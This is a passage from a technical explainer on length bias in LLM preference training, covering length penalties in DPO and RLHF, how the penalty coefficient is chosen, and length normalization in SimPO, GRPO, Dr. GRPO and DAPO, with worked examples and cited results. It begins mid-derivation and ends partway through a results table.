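The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's, so the prompt term cancels. The length terms do not, and the loss becomes

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)] + α(len(y_w) − len(y_l)))

The sign is correct even though a longer winner makes the loss smaller. The lengths in a recorded pair are fixed, so the policy can't reduce the loss by making the winner longer. The term accounts for the part of the rater's choice that length explains, so the policy has less left to learn from a pair when the winner is longer and must learn a larger difference when the winner is shorter.

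In DPO, a pair's influence on the gradient is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the full expression inside the logistic function. At the start of training, the policy equals the SFT model, so both logarithms are zero and m equals the length term. With α = 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser has a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is σ(1) = 0.73, or 2.7 times as much.

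A large enough α can reverse what the policy learns from a preference. In the running example, raters choose D over A 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.50. D is 300 tokens longer, so with α = 0.0025 the length term is 0.75. Given enough data, the policy would learn a difference of 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25 and favor A over D relative to the SFT model, as in the RL version.

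Park and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with two sets of human preferences. HH contains Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 on HH and 37.9 versus 35.2 on TL;DR, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept the average answer length much closer to the SFT model's.

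GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the data. Adding the length term at the same β slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so a large reduction in length with no clear loss in win rate is a good result.

Raising β to 0.5 shortened answers by holding the policy close to the SFT model. Runs with a lower β and a length term reached the same average length, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. Their KL divergence from the SFT model was also higher. The length term controlled length while letting the policy change in other ways, which a high β prevents.

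On HH with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising. With a length term, DPO improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits length and then fails to learn subtler features of the preferences.

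A weakness of this version is that it applies only to recorded pairs, while the RL penalty applies to every new answer, including those longer than anything in the data. Park and colleagues computed the reward implied by each trained policy, β log [π / π_SFT], and compared it with length. On the training data, the two had little or no correlation, or a negative one when the length term was strong. On the policies' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implied reward, even for policies trained with the length term.

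The tests covered one small model and two datasets, with GPT-4 as the only judge. The paper also gives inconsistent values of α for TL;DR, 0.05 in one place and 0.2 and 0.5 in another, so they are a poor guide for other runs. A later paper, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how DPO computes the likelihood of an answer without changing the preference data, on the grounds that the loss is itself sensitive to length. It reports better results than earlier methods, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

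### The opposite correction in machine translation

Translation researchers used the same linear term with the opposite sign to make outputs longer. A neural translation model scores a sentence by adding the log-probabilities of its words. None of these can be positive, so each further word can only lower the score, and the highest-scoring translation is often too short. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, added a reward γ for each word:

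s′ = s + γ · (number of words)

This is a length penalty with α = −γ. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) traces the method to older statistical translation systems, which used a similar word penalty.

The problem worsened as the search for high-scoring translations became more thorough. With a beam of 10, where the search kept ten partial translations at a time, Murray and Chiang's Russian–English outputs averaged 0.90 times the length of the correct translations. With a beam of 1,000, the ratio fell to 0.31, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct translation, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. Adding a word reward, a single tuned number for each word in the output, raised the length ratio at that beam to 1.02 and BLEU to 25.7.

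Such a correction is easier in translation because each test sentence has a reference translation that shows roughly how long the output should be, whereas a chat prompt has no single correct length. Murray and Chiang also used the word reward only during the search and did not train the model against it, so the model could not learn to exploit it.

### Length penalties for chat in recent technical reports

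The length penalties that developers disclose often apply to reasoning rather than conversation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists a length penalty among the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, where the system can check the outcome by rule. For general tasks, it describes only a generative reward model (a language model that evaluates answers in text) with separate criteria for each prompt. Those criteria may or may not include length. To study longer reasoning, DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, Speciale, on reasoning data alone with a weaker length penalty.

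NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is more explicit about chat. Responses grew rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model judged only the final answer, so the extra reasoning was neither rewarded nor penalized. The developers added a length term that compares each response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same prompt and averages to zero within the group. It has separate coefficients for the reasoning and the answer, and only high-quality responses can earn the bonus for brevity. They report that verbosity fell 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

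Under GRPO, subtracting α · len has the same effect as subtracting α · (len − group average), because the group average is the same for every response and cancels. This term therefore differs from a linear penalty in practice because of how it measures relative length, its separate coefficients and its quality condition, not because its average is zero.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) also treats the reasoning and the final answer separately. For open-ended tasks, it penalizes the final answer once its length passes a threshold and caps the penalty at −1. Another term, on the reasoning, is meant to ensure that the policy can lengthen its response only if it also reasons for longer. These terms are meant to keep the policy from satisfying the reward model with longer answers and never learning to reason on such tasks.

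The coefficient can change during a run. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), which describes a small model for conversational agents, reports that both reasoning and answers grew longer as RL progressed. The developers controlled this by strengthening group-relative penalties on each and changing how training treated overlong samples. They then found that alternately tightening and loosening these controls improved accuracy while still keeping responses shorter.

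## How is the penalty coefficient chosen?

The coefficient α sets how much reward is subtracted per token or character. Reward models score on different scales, so a value that works well in one training run may do nothing in another, or cut every answer to a sentence. Developers scale α to the spread of the rewards, try several values and compare the results, or adjust α during training until answers reach a target length.

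In the running example, the highest-scoring answer changes three times as α rises:

| α per token | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0005 | D (400 tokens) |
| 0.0005 to 0.0015 | C (300 tokens) |
| 0.0015 to 0.003 | B (200 tokens) |
| Above 0.003 | A (100 tokens) |

Each boundary is the reward gained per extra token between two neighboring answers. D scores 0.05 more than C for 100 more tokens, so it stays ahead of C only while the penalty is below 0.0005 per token. Dong and colleagues' penalty, at roughly 0.004 per token, would put A first. If another reward model's scores for the same answers were ten times as high, every boundary would also be ten times as high, and the same penalty would leave D first.

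The effect of a length penalty also depends on the KL coefficient β. The optimal policy depends on r / β and α / β, so multiplying r, α and β by the same constant leaves it unchanged. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.0025 per token cut the average length from 349 tokens to 193. At β = 1, the same penalty would cut it only from 269 to 240, because the KL penalty would keep the policy close to the SFT model, which averages 250 tokens.

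### One fixed value on 33 reward models

Huang and colleagues applied Dong and colleagues' penalty coefficient of 0.001 per character to the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Averaged across the models, the absolute value of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.209. A separate coefficient for each model could in principle have brought the correlation near zero, though a model that already favored short answers would have needed a negative coefficient.

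The penalty failed in opposite ways that the average does not show. It reversed no preferences for some models that strongly favored long answers, while others ended up favoring short answers. A model whose correlation moved from 0.2 to −0.2 would leave the average unchanged.

The penalty reverses a preference only when α times the difference in length exceeds the difference in score. With α = 0.001 per character, 600 extra characters reduce the reward by 0.6 points, which can be negligible or decisive depending on the reward model's scale.

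Huang and colleagues also examined 46 models trained with DPO, whose implied rewards can serve as scores. The penalty had no effect on most of them. They attribute this to the scores' large absolute values. Strictly, only the differences between scores matter, but these can easily be far larger than 0.6 because each score is a sum over hundreds of tokens.

The spread of lengths matters as well as the scale of the scores. Besides testing accuracy on RewardBench, Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval prompts. The penalty was less effective in this test than on RewardBench. It usually brought the rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and Chatbot Arena users, but it made one reward model's ranking worse and did not improve another's.

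They attribute this to larger length differences on AlpacaEval, which compares answers from different language models. When the same model wrote both answers, about 80% of pairs differed by less than 600 characters. On AlpacaEval, only about 40% did. Under Bradley–Terry, the 0.6-point penalty for a 600-character difference turns an even choice into a 65% preference for the shorter answer. A 2,000-character difference raises the penalty to 2 points and the preference to 88%.

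The fixed value of 0.001 did well where the differences in length were small. Huang and colleagues used it to pick DPO pairs from five answers by the same model, scored by a reward model. Compared with the unpenalized scores, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.0% to 48.4% for a Llama 3 model and from 62.8% to 67.5% for a Gemma 2 model. The value suited those reward models and answers, but these gains don't establish it as a good default. Post-hoc calibration needs no default because it estimates the length effect separately for each reward model.

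### Scaling α to the spread of the scores

The simplest way to carry α from one reward model to another is to keep its ratio to the standard deviation of the scores:

α₂ = α₁ · σ₂ / σ₁

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores on the same answers. Each should be computed over answers to a single prompt, because the scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which can inflate a standard deviation pooled across prompts.

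In the running example, σ₁ is 0.195, and C wins at α₁ = 0.001. Suppose a second reward model gives the four answers 10, 16, 19 and 20 points. Its standard deviation is 3.90, which is 20 times as large, so α₂ is 0.02. The penalized scores are then 8, 12, 13 and 12, and C wins again. If α had stayed at 0.001, D would have won with 19.6 points to C's 18.7. To get the same policy in an RL run, the developer must also multiply β by 20.

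This conversion is exact only if one model's scores are a rescaled version of the other's. Suppose instead that the second model gives 4, 12, 13 and 14 points. The standard deviation is nearly the same, at 3.96, so α₂ is still about 0.02. But B now has the highest score after the penalty, about 7.9 points to C's 6.9, because most of the spread comes from the low score for A. The conversion matches the overall spread of the scores, which need not match the reward gained per extra token.

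The average score can't replace the standard deviation in choosing α, because a reward's zero point is arbitrary. In Singhal and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the SFT model's answers averaged −0.45 on WebGPT and 4.4 on RLCD, but this gap doesn't mean RLCD needs a larger α.

Singhal and colleagues' own penalty, with α = σ / N, makes the conversion continuously during training. On RLCD, the only dataset where this run converged, the penalty shortened PPO's answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's only 44% of the time. Scaling sets α without measuring quality, so the developer needs a separate comparison like this one to tell whether the penalty was too strong.

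### Sweeping α

In a sweep, the developer trains a separate policy for each of several values of α, including zero, and plots answer quality against average length. The developer can then choose the best policy, or the one with the shortest answers among those that are good enough.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, swept several kinds of length penalty using GRPO-style training without a KL penalty. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers to math problems, with further runs on programming. In each setting, all runs had the same number of steps, and the slowest took at least 576 GPU-hours, or three days on eight GPUs. Testing five values of α would take about 2,900 GPU-hours if every run took that long.

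One run became unstable and failed, but a restart with the same settings succeeded. A developer who ran each setting once might have concluded that the penalty caused the failure.

The best policies often wrote answers of medium length. With the best penalty, one 4-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, using about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, it reached 19.5% and used over 12,000 tokens. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalized run, or slightly better. The best strength varied between models and between kinds of penalty, so a sweep on one model is of little help in choosing the strength for another.

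Runs with strong penalties also process fewer tokens, so they might look worse only because they have had less training. To check this, Nohara and colleagues compared runs of their 1.5-billion-parameter model after equal GPU-hours instead of equal steps, and accuracy was still lower under the strongest penalties.

The best coefficient can also depend on how people will use the model. As answers grew longer, the most common answer among many samples was correct on more problems, but individual samples also varied more, so the accuracy of a single sample sometimes leveled off or fell. A service that returns one answer would therefore benefit from a stronger penalty than one that samples many answers and takes a vote.

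A coefficient that looks good in a short sweep can fail later in training. In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model with a fixed penalty per token. For about 100 steps, answers became shorter with little loss of accuracy, but then both length and accuracy fell sharply.

Because length fell steadily, Su and Cardie could also plot accuracy against length using checkpoints taken every 20 steps of the same run. This takes far less compute than a sweep. However, it mixes the effect of α with that of training time, and a different α might have given better accuracy at the same length.

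### Adjusting α to hold a target length

A developer who knows how long answers should be can fix the average length and let α vary. The aim is then to maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty, on condition that answers average no more than B tokens. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the condition into a term of the objective:

L(π, α) = average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) − α · [average len(y) − B]

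For any fixed α, the term αB is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under an ordinary length penalty. The right α is the value of at least zero that minimizes L once the policy has maximized it. The derivative of L with respect to α is −[average len(y) − B]. A step of size η in the opposite direction gives the update

α ← max(0, α + η · [average len(y) − B])

The penalty coefficient grows while the average answer length is above the budget B and shrinks while it is below. It stops changing when the average equals B, or stays at zero if answers are short enough without a penalty.

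In the running example with β = 0.1 and a budget of 250 tokens, answers average 349 tokens at α = 0, so the update raises α. It settles at about 0.0016, where answers average 250 tokens. If the reward and β were both ten times larger, α would settle at 0.016 without the developer having to convert it.

The right step size η still depends on the scale of the reward. If the policy adapts fully between updates, each update near the target multiplies the remaining error in α by about 1 − η · (variance of length) / β. With β = 0.04 and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, any η above 0.000032 makes α swing more and more widely around the correct value.

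Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, applied this method to GRPO on math problems, again with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They write the multiplier as λ = αB, which makes it independent of the unit of length, and update it by

λ ← clip(λ + η · (L̄ / B − 1), 0, Λ)

where L̄ is the average length in the current batch and the clip keeps λ between zero and a ceiling Λ. Their penalty, λ · max(len / B − 1, 0), applies only to tokens beyond the budget. With the plain linear penalty, answers collapsed early in training into extremely short, degenerate text. That run partly recovered, but it finished with lower accuracy than the clipped version (47.4% versus 48.3%) and longer answers (3,281 tokens versus 2,119).

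The ceiling Λ keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. A correct answer of length len earns 1 − λ(len / B − 1), which stays positive if λ is less than B / (len − B). Liu and colleagues therefore suggest Λ = B / (L_max − B), where L_max is the generation limit. With a budget B of 1,500 tokens and a limit of 4,000, Λ is 0.6. A learned reward has no fixed margin between right and wrong, so this formula doesn't apply to RLHF. A developer could instead limit the coefficient so that good answers keep a positive advantage.

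The budget replaces α as the number to choose. With the other settings unchanged, four budgets gave these averages over four math benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |
| Budget of 1,750 | 49.11% | 2,410 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.33% | 2,119 |
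| Budget of 1,000 | 47.05% | 1,643 |

During training, answers stayed near the budget, but on the benchmarks they exceeded it every time. The benchmarks used different problems and allowed 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000, so meeting a budget in training does not guarantee the same average length in use. Accuracy also fell with each smaller budget. The update needs only a token count, but a developer still needs accuracy or another measure of quality to choose an acceptable budget.

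Liu and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 and report that the method is insensitive to the choice. However, the run with the largest step also had a lower ceiling, which would itself limit swings in λ, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the step size.

In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same update and compared it with holding the multiplier λ constant at the adaptive runs' starting value.

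| Model and target length | Constant λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 31.5% at 6,635 tokens | 33.9% at 5,873 tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 73.5% at 15,953 tokens | 74.6% at 14,428 tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 69.9% at 12,072 tokens | 70.1% at 12,042 tokens |

The adaptive version did better in the first two comparisons and about the same in the third. The experiment tested only one constant λ per target, so it shows that adapting λ can improve on an initial guess, but not that it beats a well-tuned constant. The adaptive method also needed some tuning, since its step size was ten times as large for the 8,000-token target as for the others.

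In the 1.5-billion-parameter run, λ rose until about step 150, then fell to nearly zero by step 450. Answers in training still shrank to about 2,000 tokens, half the target. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty, and a reward for correctness doesn't directly reward length, so nothing made answers longer again once they had become short. Under RLHF with a length-biased reward model, the penalty would probably have to stay, or answers would grow again.

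### Holding accuracy instead of length

A developer who doesn't know the right length can set a minimum quality and shorten answers as far as it allows. Su and Cardie raise the penalty when the policy's accuracy is above a reference level and lower it when accuracy is below:

α ← max(0, α + η · (accuracy − reference accuracy))

The reference was 0.62, the starting model's accuracy on its first training batch, and the initial α and η were both 0.001. At that initial α, 1,000 extra tokens cancel the reward for a correct answer. The penalty reached zero by about step 100 and stayed near zero. Answers on the training data shortened from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, and accuracy on the test sets fell by less than 4 percentage points. Unlike the run with a fixed penalty, this run did not collapse.

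The method has its own settings to get wrong:

| Change to the settings | Result |
|---|---|
| η reduced to 0.0001 | α fell too slowly once accuracy dropped, and answers collapsed |
| η raised to 0.01 | α oscillated sharply, and answers shortened more slowly |
| Reference accuracy lowered to 0.5 | α kept rising until about step 120, and answers later collapsed |
| Reference accuracy raised to 0.7 | α reached zero within 10 steps, and answers stayed long |

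The oscillation comes from noise in the measured accuracy. Each batch had 64 problems, so the standard error was up to about 0.06. At η = 0.01, a single batch with accuracy 0.1 below the reference reduces α from 0.001 to zero. Su and Cardie recommend setting η equal to the initial α, so that an accuracy shortfall of 0.1 removes the penalty in about ten steps.

### Measuring quality when no answer key exists

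The sweeps and adaptive runs described here all used problems with checkable answers, so accuracy could be both the reward and the measure of quality. In RLHF, the average reward is a poor substitute for accuracy. If the reward model favors length, the reward falls as answers get shorter, even when they lose only padding. An update rule that held the average reward constant would therefore relax the penalty too soon.

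Tuning α on a reward-model benchmark can make the length penalty too strong. Huang and colleagues point out that always choosing the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time on RewardBench. Tuning α for accuracy on that benchmark therefore favors short answers, even if they don't suit the prompts in the training run.

Comparing the trained policies directly is more relevant but requires a training run for each value of α. The result can also depend on the benchmark. Dong and colleagues' penalty, for example, helped on AlpacaEval 2 but hurt on Arena-Hard.

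## What does dividing by length do to a reward or a loss?

Dividing by length does not require choosing a coefficient α. Developers use the name "length normalization" for three different operations: dividing a reward model's score by the number of tokens, averaging log-probabilities over tokens in a preference loss such as DPO's, and averaging the RL training loss over tokens. Dividing the score gives arbitrary results with most reward models. Averaging log-probabilities is well defined, and several open training recipes do it. Averaging the RL loss can change how long answers become without changing the reward.

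### Dividing a reward model's score

In the running example, dividing each reward by length makes the shortest answer the best:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Reward | Reward / length | (Reward − 1.1) / length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | −0.0060 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.0040 | −0.0015 |
| C | 300 | 0.95 | 0.0032 | −0.0005 |
| D | 400 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | −0.00025 |

Subtracting 1.1 from every score doesn't change the preferences the reward model predicts, but it reverses the order after division, so D wins. Subtracting a constant between 0.2 and 0.5 makes B win instead, and one between 0.5 and 0.8 makes C win. The preference data don't determine this constant, so they can't determine the winner after division.

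Adding a constant c before dividing shows where the problem comes from:

(r + c) / len = r / len + c / len

The second term favors shorter responses when c is positive and longer ones when c is negative. With c = 100, the second term is 1.00 for A and 0.25 for D. The first term differs by only 0.0025 between them, so length almost entirely determines the ranking.

Dividing by length causes a particular problem when scores are negative, because a larger length brings a negative score closer to zero. Padding a bad answer therefore improves its score. In Singhal and colleagues' runs, the SFT model's average score was negative on WebGPT and positive on RLCD, so dividing by length would tend to reward padding on WebGPT and brevity on RLCD, for reasons unrelated to either dataset.

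Division makes more sense when zero has a fixed meaning, as in a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nohara and colleagues describe Group Filtered Policy Optimization, which can rank sampled answers by reward per token and train only on the top ones. With a reward of 1 or 0, the correct answers rank first, from shortest to longest, and the wrong answers tie at zero.

### Why DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens

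Log-probabilities also have a fixed zero. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so DPO's implicit reward is

β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] = β · sum over tokens of log [π(token) / π_SFT(token)]

The implicit reward is zero when the policy and the SFT model give the answer the same probability. If training makes every token of an answer 1% more probable and β = 0.1, the implicit reward rises in proportion to the answer's length, by 0.10 for 100 tokens and by 0.40 for 400 tokens.

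The gradient has the same property. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DPO applies the same coefficient to every token in a response. A longer preferred response has more tokens whose probabilities can be raised, so small increases across them can add up to a low loss.

### Averaging log-probabilities in SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the SFT model from the loss and used the policy's mean log-probability as the reward:

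r(x, y) = β · log π(y | x) / len(y)

The loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − margin), where the margin is a positive constant by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. There is no KL penalty, so β only sets the scale of the reward. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and a margin of 1, the winner's mean log-probability must exceed the loser's by 0.5 to meet the target, which makes its tokens about 1.65 times as probable on geometric average.

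A loss that doesn't use the SFT model can't easily avoid dividing by length. Suppose the policy gives each token a log-probability of −1, and the winner has 300 tokens while the loser has 200. The summed log-probabilities are −300 and −200, so the winner starts 100 behind because it is longer. Training on sums would have to raise the probabilities of long answers a great deal to make up the difference. The means are both −1, so neither answer starts ahead. In ordinary DPO, both answers start at zero because the loss subtracts the SFT model's log-probabilities. This partly compensates for length even though DPO doesn't divide by it.

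Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with other losses on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. For the "base" runs, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves before the preference training. For the "instruct" runs, they started from the developer's released chat model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Loss | Treatment of length | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
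|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum, compared with the SFT model | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | Sum plus a length term | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| CPO | Sum, without the SFT model | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| RRHF | Mean, without the SFT model | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SimPO | Mean, without the SFT model | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO without the division | Sum, without the SFT model | 11.9 | 19.1 | – | – |
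| SimPO without the margin | Mean, without the SFT model | 16.8 | 30.9 | – | – |

Removing the division by length hurt SimPO more than removing the margin did, and it led the policy to write long, repetitive text. CPO, another loss that sums log-probabilities without the SFT model, produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's on average.

These results show that a loss without the SFT model needs division by length, but not that DPO does, because the ablated version of SimPO lacks DPO's comparison with the SFT model. Averaging alone also isn't enough for good results. RRHF uses mean log-probabilities too, in a different ranking loss, and did worse than DPO in all four settings.

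Meng and colleagues measured how far each policy favored length by computing the rank correlation between mean log-probability and length on held-out answers. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, the last being close to the SFT model's. When the preferred answer was shorter than the rejected one, the policy trained without the division tended to give the preferred answer a lower mean log-probability.

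The correlation doesn't reliably predict how long a policy's answers will be. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama 3 instruct models trained with DPO and SimPO both wrote answers 3% to 4% shorter than the starting model's, so SimPO's advantage over DPO on Llama 3 must come from something other than shorter answers. SimPO's best model, based on Gemma 2, wrote answers 17% longer than its starting model's.

### Length-normalized DPO in open recipes

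Later recipes often keep the SFT model and divide DPO's implicit reward by length:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] / len(y)

*Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, recommends length-normalized DPO, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, follows that recommendation. The institute applied the same recipe to its next family of open models, OLMo 2, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes the released settings for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as length-normalized DPO with β = 5. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on another small model, uses the same loss and β, as does *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) when it trains an OLMo 2 model.

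Dividing by length changes the scale of β, so a β of 5 is less strict than it looks next to the 0.1 common in ordinary DPO. For a 250-token answer, each token's log-ratio gets a weight of 5 / 250 = 0.02. The weight reaches 0.1 only when the answer is as short as 50 tokens.

*Limite 1B* gives the usual reason for the division. With a sum, the difference in reward between two answers of unequal length partly reflects their lengths, and a mean puts both on a per-token scale. But this doesn't remove a preference for length from the data. Suppose again that the SFT model writes A, B, C and D equally often, and that training fits the preferences in the running example exactly. Length-normalized DPO then gives

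log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] = len(y) · (r(x, y) − k) / β

where k is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 25, which gives a 250-token answer the same weight per token as β = 0.1 in ordinary DPO, the policy writes D 61% of the time and averages 345 tokens. Ordinary DPO gives 57% and 349 tokens.

The length barely changes because raters still prefer D, whereas Park and colleagues' length term can make the policy favor A. Real training stops well before an exact fit, so the division could matter more there than in this calculation.

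Direct comparisons with ordinary DPO show little difference in win rates. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tests three models on the first version of AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for length:

| Loss | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 94.7% | 91.7% | 79.6% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 93.0% | 91.3% | 78.4% |
| Length-normalized DPO with a regularization term | 94.3% | 91.3% | 81.2% |

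On its own, dividing by length lowered the win rate by 0.4 to 1.6 points, a drop small enough that the judge's preference for length could explain it. Adding the regularization term raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.7 to 1.9 points, so some of the benefit attributed to length-normalized losses may come from other changes made along with the division.

### Sampling tokens instead of averaging them

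SamPO, the method in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), still sums token log-ratios but uses the same number of tokens from each response. If the winner has 400 tokens and the loser 100, SamPO sums all of the loser's log-ratios and a random sample of 100 of the winner's.

On average, the difference in reward is then the difference between the two means, multiplied by the length of the shorter answer. A difference in length within a pair no longer has a direct effect, but a pair of long answers can still produce a larger difference in reward than a pair of short ones, as in ordinary DPO. Averaging removes both effects. Sampling also adds noise, because each draw leaves out most of the longer answer's tokens.

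### Averaging the loss in GRPO

GRPO gives each response a single advantage and applies it to every token. The original version averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the G responses in the group, so each token of response i has the weight

A_i / (G · len(y_i))

where A_i is the advantage. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth as much penalty per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens. The reward is zero for both, so the difference comes entirely from the loss.

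Apart from PPO-style clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, this is equivalent to dividing each advantage by the length of the response and then summing over tokens. A wrong answer in a group with some correct ones has a negative advantage and, as with negative scores, dividing by a larger length brings it closer to zero. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, which have positive advantages, the division favors short ones.

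Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this effect of the loss may partly explain why answers grow during RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained for reasoning by RL without supervised fine-tuning, wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective* found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although the PPO objective as written sums over tokens. The mistake predates GRPO. The paper suggests that it may have come from pretraining code, where every training sequence fills a context of the same length and dividing by that length is harmless.

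Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the generation limit, instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are almost always answered correctly or almost always wrongly.

Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on math problems separately with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five math benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Answer lengths differed in a similar way for a Llama model with extra math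 pretraining. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes to GRPO at once, we can't tell from these runs how much of the effect comes from the length division alone.

### Giving every token the same weight

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RL system for reasoning models, divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole group. Every token in a group then has the same weight, apart from its advantage. But a token in a group of 16,000 tokens has a tenth of the weight of one in a group of 1,600. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, which removes this difference between groups too.

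Equal weights per token let long responses dominate the update. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out that if wrong answers are longer than correct ones, the wrong answers have more total influence. Their alternative averages over the tokens of the correct answers and of the wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers behind it. Suppose that a group contains two correct answers and two wrong ones, with advantages of +1 and −1. The weights per token, multiplied by 1,000, are:

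| Answer | Average per response (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Balanced aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 2.50 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −2.50 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.67 | −0.45 |

Under GRPO and balanced aggregation, the correct and the wrong answers have equal total weight. Under DAPO, the wrong answers have 73% of the total weight because they contain 1,100 of the 1,500 tokens. Unlike GRPO, balanced aggregation gives every token in the two wrong answers the same weight.

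Huang and colleagues call DAPO's imbalance a bias, but Liu and colleagues use "bias" to mean a departure from the gradient of the expected reward. That gradient sums over tokens, so long wrong answers contribute more terms than short correct ones, as they also do in Dr. GRPO. *VL Norm* (2025) classifies the divisors in GRPO and DAPO as biased and Dr. GRPO's constant as unbiased but high in variance, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Because unbiased estimates can be noisy, a rule that departs from the exact gradient may train more reliably.

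### Which average works better

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of math problems for 500 steps each, changing only how the loss was averaged. The table gives accuracy at the last step, averaged over six benchmarks of math and programming:

| Model and training problems | Average per response | Average over all tokens | Balanced aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
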